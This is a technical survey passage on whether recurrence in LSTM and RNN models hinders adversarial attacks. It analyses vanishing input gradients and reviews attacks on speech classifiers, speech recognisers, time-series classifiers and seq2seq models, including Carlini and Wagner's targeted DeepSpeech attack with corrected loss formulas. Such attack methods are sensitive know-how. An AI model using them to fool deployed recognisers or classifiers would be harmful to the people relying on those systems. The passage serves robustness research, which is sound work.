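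LAS and RNN-T both feed tokens back, but they differ in how audio reaches the decoder's state. In LAS, the context vector $c_{i-1}$ enters the state directly, so a tiny change to the sound shifts the state slightly even if no character changes. The prediction network of an RNN-T receives only tokens, so a perturbation changes its state only if it changes a token, and the shift can then be large and sudden.

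This difference affects the input gradient. To calculate the loss of a chosen text, an attacker feeds that text into the decoder. In an RNN-T, this fixes every $g_u$, so the gradient reaches the audio only through the encoder, not through the prediction network's LSTM. If the encoder is a Conformer, the gradient passes through no recurrent step, even though the recogniser contains an LSTM. In LAS, part of the gradient passes through the decoder's LSTM, from later characters back to the context vectors of earlier ones.

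## The view that recurrence hinders attackers

As the input gradient passes through a recurrent layer, the state update at each time step multiplies it by another matrix. Researchers who think that recurrence hinders attackers point mainly to the effect of these multiplications on the gradient. The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that reads a whole sequence and decides from the last state alone, as classifiers that recognise a speaker, an emotion or an abnormal heartbeat often do.

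### The input gradient as a product of matrices

For a simple recurrent network with $n$ steps and a loss $L$ that depends only on the last state $s_n$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n}\,(D_n W)(D_{n-1} W)\cdots(D_{k+1} W)\,D_k U, \qquad D_t = \mathrm{diag}(1 - s_t^2)$$

The gradient contains one factor $D_t W$ for every step between the input and the end of the sequence. With a single hidden unit, a weight of 0.9 and a tanh slope of 0.8, each factor is 0.72, and 50 steps shrink the gradient to about $7 \times 10^{-8}$ of its original size. With a weight of 1.5 and the same slope, each factor is 1.2, and the gradient grows about 9,000-fold over 50 steps.

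For matrices, the relevant quantity is the norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

$$\|D_t W\| \le \|D_t\|\,\|W\| \le \gamma\,\sigma_{\max}(W),$$

where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function: 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic function. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this bound to show when gradients vanish. If $\gamma\,\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is below 1, the gradient shrinks at least exponentially with distance. It can explode only if $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is above $1/\gamma$, and even then it need not, because flat parts of the tanh curve can pull the factors back below 1.

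Pascanu and colleagues state the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but their proof bounds the norm. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) uses the largest singular value, which is the safe version. For example, a $W$ whose two rows are both (3, −3) has only zero eigenvalues, but if the tanh slopes of the two units are 1 and 0.5, the gradient can grow by a factor of 1.5 at every step.

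This theory was about training, so it concerned the gradient with respect to the weights, which sums contributions from every time step. If the contributions from distant steps vanish, the recent ones remain, and the network still learns, although mostly short-range patterns. The gradient with respect to a single input $x_k$ has no such sum over time steps, because $x_k$ enters the network only once. Training can therefore go well while the input gradient is close to zero over most of the sequence.

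The matrix product also describes what happens in the forward direction. A small change $\delta$ to $x_k$ moves the last state by approximately

$$(D_n W)\cdots(D_{k+1} W)\,D_k U\,\delta.$$

So when the gradient is tiny, the small change has a tiny effect. Similarly, *On Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks Quantization* (2024) notes that if $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is below 1 and the sequence is long, the last state cannot effectively retain the first inputs. Such recurrence would hinder an attacker who works on early inputs, because they would get a weak signal about what to change and any change they made would have little effect. It would also make the network bad at using early inputs for its task.

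### Why storing information can make the gradient vanish

The gradient can vanish even if a useful network needs a larger $W$ to remember things. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that remembering can itself make the gradient vanish, so storing information for an arbitrary time and resisting noise in the input conflict with training by gradient descent.

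Their simplest example is a single neuron with $s_t = \tanh(w s_{t-1} + x_t)$. If $w$ is above 1 and there is no input, the neuron has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative, so its sign can store one bit. For $w = 1.25$ the resting values are about 0.71 and −0.71. The slope of tanh there is about 0.50, so each step back in time multiplies the gradient by about 0.62, even though the weight is above 1. After 50 steps, about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ of the gradient is left.

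The general result concerns attractors, which are states or sets of states to which the network returns after a small disturbance. Each attractor of the kind studied has a region around it where the update pulls nearby states together. While the state is in this region, noise can't easily dislodge it, and the derivative of the current state with respect to the initial state falls exponentially towards 0. Outside the region, small differences can grow, so noise may push the network to a different attractor and erase the stored bit.

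Bengio and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles an adversarial attack. They used gradient descent to adjust the first three inputs to the neuron so that it would end near a chosen value, 0.8 or −0.8, after further steps of random noise. An attacker who wanted a particular output and could change only the first three inputs would do the same calculation. Gradient descent became very unlikely to succeed as the sequences got longer.

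This is probably the most direct support for the view in the early literature, but the noise in the experiment also made the task hard. Its variance was 0.2, so a typical value was about 0.45. If $w$ stays near 1.25, noise of that size can flip the neuron by itself, and no choice of the first three inputs would then be reliable.

The input can also change the state even when the gradient vanishes. Bengio and colleagues point out that inputs below a threshold never change the sign the neuron stores, while larger inputs change it if they last long enough. For $w = 1.25$ the threshold is about 0.08. Suppose the neuron is resting at −0.71 and an attacker adds 0.1 at every step. After 23 steps the state becomes positive, and it stays positive when the attacker stops.

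An estimate based on the gradient at the resting state misses this, because it has the constant push moving the state only from −0.71 to about −0.58. An attacker who recomputes the gradient along the way would do better, because the factor per step rises above 1 once the state is between about −0.45 and 0.45. The initial gradient describes only how the neuron responds to small changes, and the neuron is much less robust to somewhat larger ones.

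### The LSTM's memory path

The memory that keeps an LSTM's training gradients alive over long distances should also help the attacker. With the gates and the candidate held fixed, its derivative over many steps is

$$\frac{\partial c_n}{\partial c_k}\bigg|_{\text{direct}} = \mathrm{diag}(f_n \odot f_{n-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{k+1}).$$

This direct path contains no weight matrix and no tanh slope between one memory and the next. What survives depends only on the forget gates, and small differences between them have a large effect over 150 steps, which is three seconds of speech at 50 frames per second:

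| Forget gate | Left after 50 steps | Left after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.048 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.00046 |
| 0.90 | 0.0052 | 0.00000014 |

With a gate of 0.98, the first frame still has about a twentieth of the last frame's influence, but with a gate of 0.9 it has practically none. Whether gradients vanish in an LSTM therefore depends on the trained network's gate values for the inputs in question.

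With the gates' own dependence on the previous memory included, the derivative over one step is

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(f_t) + \big[A_f W_f + A_i W_i + A_g W_g\big]\,\mathrm{diag}\big(o_{t-1} \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_{t-1})\big),$$

where the three diagonal matrices have the entries $c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1-f_t)$ for $A_f$, $g_t \odot i_t \odot (1-i_t)$ for $A_i$, and $i_t \odot (1-g_t^2)$ for $A_g$. These extra terms can enlarge the gradient or cancel part of it. They are small when the forget gate is near 0 or 1 and the input gate is near 0, which is roughly the condition of a cell that is just holding on to its contents.

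In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio attributed the difficulty of learning such dependencies to the number of multiplications between distant steps. They added units that update on slower time scales, so that some paths between those steps contain fewer multiplications. Any such shortcut carries gradients for an attack as well as for training.

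### An experiment on speech classifiers

Gong and Poellabauer (2018) applied the vanishing-gradient argument to attacks in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*. Paralinguistics is the study of how people speak rather than what they say. They targeted classifiers that guess a speaker's sex, emotion or identity from the raw waveform, and in particular an existing recurrent design, which they call WaveRNN.

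WaveRNN splits the audio into 40-millisecond frames and processes each one separately with eight convolutional layers. An LSTM layer with 64 units then processes the frames in order, and a final layer classifies the clip. Gong and Poellabauer padded short recordings with zeros and cut long ones so that every clip lasted six seconds. At 16,000 samples per second, each clip has 96,000 samples, and the LSTM processes it in 150 steps.

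When Gong and Poellabauer calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each sample, it was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples and noticeable only for the last 36,000, or 2.25 seconds. The LSTM had not prevented the gradient from vanishing, and they suggest that it still forgets some of its input. This explanation fits their numbers, since the last 36,000 samples correspond to about 56 steps, and a gradient multiplied by 0.92 on average at each step would shrink to about 1% of its size after 56 steps.

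They concluded that gradient attacks on recurrent networks fail on long inputs, and called this an inherent problem with these networks. So they built a substitute, WaveCNN, which had the same front-end design but used six more convolutional layers in place of the LSTM. Its gradient was spread over the whole clip. They made adversarial examples for WaveCNN by applying FGSM twice, then tested them on both models.

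The recordings came from IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 utterances by ten speakers. For emotion, the models only had to tell sad speech from angry speech, and for identity they chose among four speakers. The two models were about equally accurate before the attack. The table gives their error rates in percent, with the amplitude scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Limit $\varepsilon$ | WaveRNN (LSTM) | WaveCNN (substitute) | Random guessing |
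|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the speaker | 0.02 | 12 → 31 | 12 → 25 | 50 |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 16 → 48 | 15 → 42.5 | 50 |
| Speaker identity | 0.032 | 31 → 62 | 29 → 44 | 75 |

(The paper also gives WaveCNN an accuracy of 73% on speaker identity, which would mean an initial error of 27% rather than 29%.)

Ten listeners heard five of the adversarial examples with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. They identified the emotion correctly every time and the speaker's sex 98% of the time, and judged all the clips to be natural speech. The changes were audible, but according to Gong and Poellabauer they sounded like ordinary noise, which makes the attack hard for a listener to notice.

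The recurrent model did worse than the substitute on all three tasks, although the attack was designed for the substitute. Its error rose by 31 percentage points on speaker identity, compared with 15 for WaveCNN. Whatever effect the LSTM had on the gradient, it did not protect the classifier, because an attacker could find the perturbation using the substitute.

As the perturbation grew, WaveCNN's error rose steadily, while WaveRNN's error barely changed until $\varepsilon$ passed a certain level and then jumped. The single neuron with a threshold behaves the same way, but Gong and Poellabauer did not examine the LSTM's states, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

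Gong and Poellabauer played listeners white noise at the same level but report no classifier error rates for that noise, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the attack being adversarial. If WaveRNN copes worse with noise in general, its higher error would be weak evidence about gradients or transfer. Gong and Poellabauer think the examples transferred because both models have the same kind of front-end layers and probably learned similar features. If so, the attack worked mostly through the front end, which isn't recurrent.

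### Problems with the vanishing-gradient argument

Gong and Poellabauer also offer a proof that the gradient must vanish, but it has two gaps. Because the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, they conclude that the derivative of $s_{j+1}$ with respect to $s_j$ has a norm of at most 1. But that derivative is $D_{j+1} W$, and their bound leaves out $W$, so it is guaranteed only if the norm of $W$ is at most 1. For example, a weight of 2 and a slope of 0.8 give a derivative of 1.6.

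Even when every factor is at most 1, the product need not approach zero. For example, the factors $1 - 1/t^2$ for $t = 2, 3, 4, \dots$ are all below 1, but their product approaches 1/2. *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) correctly states that factors of at most 1 make vanishing gradients possible. Vanishing is certain if the factors stay below a fixed number less than 1, as Pascanu and colleagues assumed. Making $W$ orthogonal helps keep the factors near 1, because multiplying by it preserves the length of every vector, but the tanh slopes can still shrink the gradient.

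The measured gradient was still close to zero over most of the clip, and the forget gates can explain why. However, the proof concerned a simple recurrent network of unlimited length, not the 150-step LSTM that was measured. The result is best treated as specific to one trained model, and it may or may not hold for others.

A more serious problem is that a small gradient need not make an attack fail. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it would move a sample by the full $\varepsilon$ whether the component were $10^{-7}$ or 1. The perturbation would therefore have values of the right sign throughout the clip, whereas Gong and Poellabauer expected meaningful values only at the end. The early values would have little effect on the loss.

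The sign is lost only if the gradient becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, a limit that Park and Sokół stress in *On asymptotic learning signals in recurrent networks*. How soon this happens depends on the number format. The usual 32-bit format represents values down to about $10^{-38}$ at full precision, and a gradient multiplied by 0.72 at each step reaches that size after about 270 steps. In the 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which the same gradient reaches after about 50 steps. For the LSTM in this experiment, 150 steps at 0.92 leave about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is well within the 32-bit range. An attacker can also multiply the loss by a large constant to keep small gradients within range, as engineers do in training.

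Gong and Poellabauer do not report running FGSM on WaveRNN, so their paper does not show that the attack fails. They saw a nearly flat gradient, decided that the direct attack was unsuitable, and used the substitute instead. The direct attack might have worked quite well on the last 2.25 seconds alone, since that still leaves 36,000 samples to adjust. Carlini and Wagner did find FGSM ineffective on DeepSpeech, but they were trying to produce a chosen transcript, and an iterative attack on the same LSTM succeeded.

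The early gradient might be small for either of two reasons. The model may not use the early audio, because two seconds of speech are often enough to recognise a voice. The small gradient is then accurate, and the attacker loses nothing by concentrating on the end. Alternatively, the model may depend on the early audio but have settled into a stable state, like the neuron at −0.71. The gradient is then misleading, because small changes have no effect but larger ones do.

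Pascanu and colleagues describe why the two cases look alike. If the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one is zero, small changes to the early state do not affect the late one, because the network converges to the same attractor from any nearby state. Replacing the first 3.75 seconds of a clip with another speaker's voice could distinguish the cases. If the classification stays the same, the model was ignoring that part. Gong and Poellabauer report no such test, and their experiment included none of the standard checks for gradient masking.

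The average recording lasted 4.46 seconds and was padded with about 1.5 seconds of zeros. If the zeros came at the end, the LSTM had to retain information from the speech through 38 silent steps, and much of the region with a noticeable gradient was silence. In that case, the classifier could hardly have been relying only on the last moments of its input.

The argument is also much weaker for speech recognisers than for clip classifiers. A CTC model produces character probabilities at every frame, so the loss depends on every state. Writing $\partial L/\partial s_t$ for the direct effect of the state at step $t$ on the loss, the input gradient is

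$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \sum_{t=k}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t}\,(D_t W)\cdots(D_{k+1} W)\,D_k U.$$

The term with $t = k$ contains no matrix product. An early frame may have little influence on the last word, but it strongly affects the character spoken at that moment, which is usually what the attacker wants to change. A classifier that averages all its states has a similar short path for every frame. A bidirectional network also reads the input in reverse, so the first frames come near the end of that pass. Vanishing gradients hinder an attacker mainly when the output depends only on the last state, the network reads in one direction, and the attacker has to change frames far from the end.

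### TSFool and the claim that loops prevent differentiation

In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that the loop in a recurrent network "prevents direct model differentiation". They studied LSTMs that classify time series, such as electrocardiograms, and argued that most of the gradient is not directly available, so attacks developed for image classifiers work poorly on recurrent ones.

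The first part of this is wrong, because unrolling the network removes the loop and gives the exact gradient. Wang and colleagues cite Papernot and colleagues for the difficulty, but Papernot and colleagues dealt with it by unrolling.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge unrolling but argue instead that it is inefficient and scales badly to long series. This concern is fair in principle, because the computation takes time proportional to the length of the series and has to store every state. But it did not matter in their own experiments, where they used a standard software library to run FGSM and five other attacks with full access to the same LSTMs. FGSM took 0.0018 seconds per example on average, compared with 0.0230 seconds for TSFool.

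TSFool does not use gradients. It first builds a simplified imitation of the LSTM, called a weighted finite automaton. The automaton divides the range of input values into small intervals and the LSTM's behaviour into a limited number of states, then records how often each interval leads from one state to another. Because it groups inputs by their visible values, its measure of similarity is supposed to be closer to a person's.

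The program then looks for series that the imitation classifies correctly and the LSTM gets wrong. For each of these, it finds the most similar series from the same class that the LSTM gets right. It moves the second series towards the first until just before the LSTM changes its answer, then adds a little noise to change the answer. Each pair yields a batch of adversarial examples. The method can't start if the LSTM makes no suitable mistakes on the available data.

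On ten datasets, TSFool had an average success rate of 87.76%, while the gradient attacks ranged from 69.90% to 83.53%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because TSFool selected the series it attacked, while the other attacks were scored on every test series, including those the LSTM already misclassified. The gradient attacks' lower rates therefore don't necessarily support the view that recurrent networks resist them.

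On ECG200, a set of electrocardiograms with two classes, the LSTM classified 74% of the series correctly, and Auto-Attack, a standard combination of strong attacks, had a success rate of exactly 74%. If success means a wrong label at the end, an attack that flipped every prediction would also score 74%, because it would make the correct 74% wrong and the wrong 26% correct. Auto-Attack may therefore have changed every prediction. Its success rate also matches the classifier's accuracy on three other datasets. TSFool's success rate of 94.29% on ECG200 is much higher but could well reflect less complete control over the classifier.

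Wang and colleagues also tested the other attacks on the series that TSFool had selected, which is a fairer comparison. In the table, PGD is an iterative version of FGSM, and C&W is an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner that also tries to keep the change small. The last column gives the size of the change as a percentage of the range of values in the data:

| Attack | Success on all test series | Success on TSFool's series | Size of change on TSFool's series |
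|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 83.94% | 77.20% |
| PGD | 76.84% | 81.01% | 45.12% |
| C&W | 69.90% | 81.15% | 5.65% |
| Auto-Attack | 80.11% | 84.29% | 45.10% |
| TSFool | – | 87.76% | 4.63% |

The gap between TSFool and Auto-Attack shrinks to about 3.5 percentage points. TSFool makes far smaller changes than FGSM, PGD and Auto-Attack, so it may well be the better choice for someone who wants the altered series to look natural. But C&W's changes are nearly as small, and it uses the same gradients that the loop was supposed to block. C&W is slow, at about three seconds per example, but the loop can't be the main reason, because FGSM obtains a gradient from the same networks in milliseconds.

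Wang and colleagues tested LSTMs on adversarial examples that other researchers had made for a residual network, a convolutional design without recurrence, and the attack failed almost completely. Its average success rate was 19.54%, but the LSTMs misclassified about 21% of the unaltered test series anyway, so the transferred examples seem to have caused almost no additional errors. Gong and Poellabauer's examples transferred easily from a convolutional network to an LSTM, but their two models had the same type of front end and the same training data. Other researchers have blamed recurrence for poor transfer between speech recognisers, but these two results leave open whether the LSTM or other differences between the models were responsible.

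## The view that an unrolled recurrent network is an ordinary target

Researchers who think that recurrence makes no real difference to attacks argue that an unrolled recurrent network is a deep network with repeated weights. The chain rule gives its exact input gradient, which an attacker can use in the same methods that work on image classifiers. If the depth makes the loss strongly curved, the attacker takes more and smaller steps. The evidence for this view is mostly successful attacks, so its strength depends on which recurrent networks they succeeded against and how much they changed the input.

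### Replacing words in film reviews

Papernot and colleagues studied attacks on recurrent networks in 2016 because earlier work on Jacobian-based attacks had left networks with cycles to future work. They attacked their LSTM film-review classifier using the Jacobian of the unrolled network. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews and changed, on average, 9.18 of a review's 71.06 words, or about 13%.

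The rule for choosing a replacement uses only signs. Let $J[i,y]$ be the derivative of the output for the current class $y$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of word $i$, which has 128 coordinates. The attack picks the dictionary word $z$ that minimises

$$\big\| \mathrm{sgn}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sgn}(J[i,y]) \big\|,$$

so that moving from $x_i$ to $z$ goes against the gradient in as many coordinates as possible. Suppose embeddings had three coordinates, the word were (0.2, −0.1, 0.5) and the gradient had the signs +, −, +. The word (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) would fit in all three coordinates. The word (−2, −0.5, 0.1) would fit in only two, so the attack would prefer the first, even though the second moves much further in the first coordinate.

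As printed, the algorithm computes the Jacobian for the original review and keeps using it while the words change. If the experiment followed the algorithm exactly, one Jacobian stayed useful through about nine replacements, so the classifier can't have been very nonlinear. But Papernot and colleagues don't compare their results with replacing words at random, so it is hard to tell how much the Jacobian contributed.

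The network was also an easy case for a gradient attack. Between the LSTM and the output was a mean pooling layer, which averaged the LSTM's outputs $h_t$ over all $n$ words. With $\bar h$ for this average, the input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar h}\,\sum_{t=k}^{n} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_k}.$$

In the term with $t = k$, the gradient passes from the average to word $k$ without crossing another time step. Every word in a review has such a path, including the first. The experiment therefore shows that unrolling gives a usable gradient, but not that the gradient would still be usable after 70 state updates.

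The model's low accuracy on new reviews (78.21%) and the changes in the reviews' meaning weaken the result further. If a replacement such as "Excellent" makes a negative review partly positive, the classifier's new answer is not clearly an error.

### An error signal at every frame

Speech recognisers trained with CTC give the attacker short paths too, because they produce an output at every frame. Let $a_t(k)$ be the network's output for symbol $k$ at frame $t$ before the conversion to a probability $p_t(k)$. The derivation in *Online Sequence Training of Recurrent Neural Networks with Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2015) leads to

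$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t(k)} = p_t(k) - \gamma_t(k).$$

Here $\gamma_t(k)$ is the probability that frame $t$ carries symbol $k$, given that the network produces the desired text. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) describes the same difference as the gap between the expected alignment and the model's current prediction. (It writes the derivative with respect to $\ln p_t(k)$, but the formula holds for the outputs before normalisation.)

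In the earlier example with three frames and the text "ab", the five alignments were aab, abb, a–b, –ab and ab–. Four of them have "a" at the first frame, so $\gamma_1(a)$ is 0.8 if all symbols start with a probability of 1/3. The gradient for that output is 0.33 − 0.8, or about −0.47. The other values follow in the same way:

| Frame | a | b | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.47 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
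| 2 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.47 | 0.13 |

A negative value means that raising the output lowers the loss. An attacker who wants "ab" should therefore mainly raise "a" at the first frame and "b" at the last. Each gradient enters the network at its own frame and can reach that frame's audio without passing through a product of recurrent matrices. The values of $\gamma_t$ depend on the other frames only through the sum over alignments, which the attacker computes after the network has finished.

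The gradient of an unrolled network still includes the recurrent terms. A change to the input that produces the attacker's chosen character at frame 10 also alters the network's state, which may make the character at frame 20 wrong. The attacker therefore has to get many outputs right at once, and the first attempt to do this on a recurrent recogniser mostly failed.

### Houdini

In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a recogniser with two convolutional layers, seven bidirectional LSTM layers and a CTC loss. Their main concern was the loss function. An attacker who wants to make a recogniser useless tries to raise its word error rate, but that rate is a count of wrong words and has no useful gradient. The CTC loss has one, but a higher CTC loss does not always mean more wrong words.

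Their substitute multiplies the error measure by a smooth factor. Let $g(x,y)$ be the network's score for the correct text, $g(x,\hat y)$ its score for another text, and $\ell(\hat y,y)$ the word error rate between the two texts. The Houdini loss is

$$\bar\ell_H = P\big[g(x,y) - g(x,\hat y) < \gamma\big]\cdot \ell(\hat y, y),$$

where $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 1/2. If the wrong text leads by 2, the probability is about 0.98, and the loss is close to the actual error rate. Raising this loss means lowering the score of the correct text and raising that of the other, and the attacker can compute both effects by ordinary backpropagation.

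Cisse and colleagues first ran an untargeted attack on 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, using "Forty Two" as the alternative text for every clip. With the smallest perturbation, the word error rate was 2.3 times as high as when the attack used the CTC loss. They also asked about 100 listeners to match a sound to either the original or the altered clip. The listeners were right 53.73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

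The targeted attack worked much less well. It could move the transcript towards a target that sounded similar to the original, but not towards a very different one. For the sentence "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness", the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness". The recogniser produced "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser". Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech recognisers than on image models.

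The targeted attack may have failed because of a weakness in the attack rather than the network's recurrence. A stronger attack soon made another LSTM recogniser output arbitrary sentences. The earlier failure could have been cited as evidence that recurrence hinders attackers, since the targeted attack needed precise control over a sequence. The untargeted attack only had to cause errors, so its success fits either view.

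### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation that makes Mozilla's DeepSpeech produce an exact target text $t$. They measured loudness by the largest sample in a signal, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{dB}(x) = \max_i\, 20\log_{10}(x_i), \qquad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = \mathrm{dB}(\delta) - \mathrm{dB}(x)$$

A perturbation at −20 dB has a peak one tenth as high as the recording's, and one at −40 dB a peak one hundredth as high. Requiring the transcript to equal $t$ is awkward for gradient descent, because a transcript changes in jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore put the CTC loss $\ell$ of the target text into the objective and limited the loudness separately:

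$$\min_\delta\ |\delta|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant $c$ determines how much matching the target text counts relative to keeping the change small. The attack started with a generous limit $\tau$ and lowered it each time it found a perturbation that worked, until it could find no more. Each search used up to 5,000 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

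The attack adjusts the whole recording at once. Earlier work on "hidden voice commands", which are synthetic noises that a recogniser transcribes as speech, built the audio one frame at a time. On a recurrent network, a frame-by-frame method fixes the early frames before it can account for their effect on later ones. In the joint optimisation, the gradient for each sample includes its effect on every output.

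Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. Their attack produced the chosen transcript exactly for all 1,000 pairs. The average perturbation was at −31 dB, so its peak was about 2.8% of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB to −45 dB, or from about 18% to 0.6% of the recording's peak.

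Longer recordings made a given target text easier to reach, although each additional character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion. If the main obstacle were gradients fading over many steps, longer recordings should have been harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that speech is easy to silence, which took less than −45 dB of distortion. In a long recording, the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and keep those that nearly match the target, while a short one forces them to create new sounds.

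Their plot of the loss for one example shows why the targets were attainable. The transcript matched the target text once the CTC loss fell below about 10, a probability of only 0.00005. A loss below $\ln 2$ is sufficient but far from necessary, because the remaining probability is spread over a huge number of other texts.

### A loss that stops when a character is right

The CTC loss wastes some of the attacker's effort. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", minimising the CTC loss still makes the "A" more A-like, although only the last character needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore designed a loss for each frame that drops to zero as soon as the target symbol is ahead of the others:

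$$\ell(y,t) = \max\Big(\max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'} - y_t,\ 0\Big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the network's output for the target symbol. If the output is 3.5 for "X" and 2.0 for "D", the loss is 1.5, and it reaches zero when the two outputs are equal.

The 2018 paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, so minimising the loss as printed would push the target symbol below its rivals. The version above follows the paper's surrounding text and matches the loss that Carlini and Wagner used for images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The 2018 formula for silencing speech has the same reversal, so anyone reimplementing the attack from the printed formulas would need to correct both.

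The new loss can be computed only if each frame has an assigned symbol. So Carlini and Wagner first ran the attack with the CTC loss, recorded the most probable symbol at each frame of the result, and kept this alignment fixed. They then started from the first perturbation and reduced it using the new loss. They also gave each character its own constant $c_i$, since some characters are harder to produce than others and a single constant has to be large enough for the hardest.

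This lowered the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB, or about 1.3% of the recording's peak. However, the quieter examples are guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol at each frame. With a beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original text but did not match the target exactly.

The per-frame loss also let Carlini and Wagner reach DeepSpeech's maximum output of one character per frame, or 50 characters per second, with changes averaging −18 dB. This is nearly four times as dense as the earlier example of 40 characters in three seconds. An LSTM trained on ordinary speech has presumably learned that characters don't arrive at every frame, but the attacker could override this pattern with a much louder change, whose peak was ten times as high as at −38 dB.

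The attack also worked on recordings without speech. Carlini and Wagner altered five-second clips of classical music so that the model transcribed them as phrases from Common Voice, with an average distortion of −20 dB. This took 20,000 steps instead of 5,000.

### Why one step was not enough

FGSM did not produce chosen transcripts on DeepSpeech. To see why, Carlini and Wagner measured the CTC loss while moving away from a recording in two directions. One was the FGSM direction, given by the signs of the gradient at the starting point. The other led towards an adversarial example that the iterative attack had found. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster in the FGSM direction. Farther away, it levelled off in that direction but kept falling in the other until the model produced the chosen transcript.

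The gradient was therefore informative at the start but soon out of date. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the nonlinearity of both the cepstral coefficient calculation and the many successive LSTM updates. The second source supports a mild version of the view that recurrence hinders attackers. If the LSTM makes the loss nonlinear, an attacker has to recompute the gradient many times, even if the attack eventually succeeds.

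The experiment did not separate the two causes. Applying FGSM directly to the coefficients could do so, since only the network's nonlinearity would remain. So could keeping the audio processing and replacing the LSTM with non-recurrent layers. Without such a comparison, the failure of FGSM is not evidence about recurrence in particular.

The task itself may be a third cause. A targeted attack on a sentence has to bring dozens of frames to the right symbol at the same time, but a single FGSM step moves every sample by the same amount. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM could still cause untargeted errors on the same recogniser, so the nonlinearity of the audio processing and the LSTM prevented, at most, the precise control needed to produce a chosen sentence.

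### Translation and summarisation

An encoder-decoder's output does not follow its input frame by frame, so attackers have no fixed position at which to place the word they want. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked two such models, one that translated English into German and one that summarised news sentences. Both used an LSTM encoder and a decoder with attention.

They set two goals. In the "non-overlapping" attack, every position in the output must have a different word from before. In the keyword attack, chosen words must appear somewhere in the output. For keywords $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and decoder outputs $z_t$, the loss is

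$$L = \sum_i \min_t\ m_t\Big(\max\big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{y \ne k_i} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k_i)}\big\}\Big).$$

The inner part is almost the same as Carlini and Wagner's per-frame loss, with a margin $\epsilon$ by which the keyword's score should exceed every other word's. The minimum over $t$ matches each keyword to the position where it is closest to having the highest score. The mask $m_t$ excludes positions that a keyword already occupies, so that two keywords aren't matched to the same position.

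The discrete input caused more trouble than the recurrence. When Cheng and colleagues optimised the embeddings freely and then replaced each one with the nearest real word, all 100 keyword attacks failed. They therefore mapped the embeddings back to real words after every gradient step. They also penalised the change to each word's embedding with the term $\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2$, which drives most of the changes to exactly zero, so only a few words differ.

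The table gives the results for three collections of news sentences, which averaged 30 to 36 words, and for 500 image captions, which averaged 11.5 words:

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word at every position | 84–86% | 2.2–2.9 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 88–97% | 5.0–5.6 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
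| Three keywords | 37–43% | 8.9–9.4 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The first goal is weaker than it sounds, because a word may reappear in another position. For example, changing the summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world" counts as a success, although three of the five new words were also in the old summary.

Many of the altered inputs no longer mean the same thing as the originals. "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". The attack changed the beginning of a sentence about food shortages in North Korea to "north detectives is apprehended" to get "police arrest" into the summary. Mentioning police and an arrest is a fairly sensible way to summarise the altered sentence.

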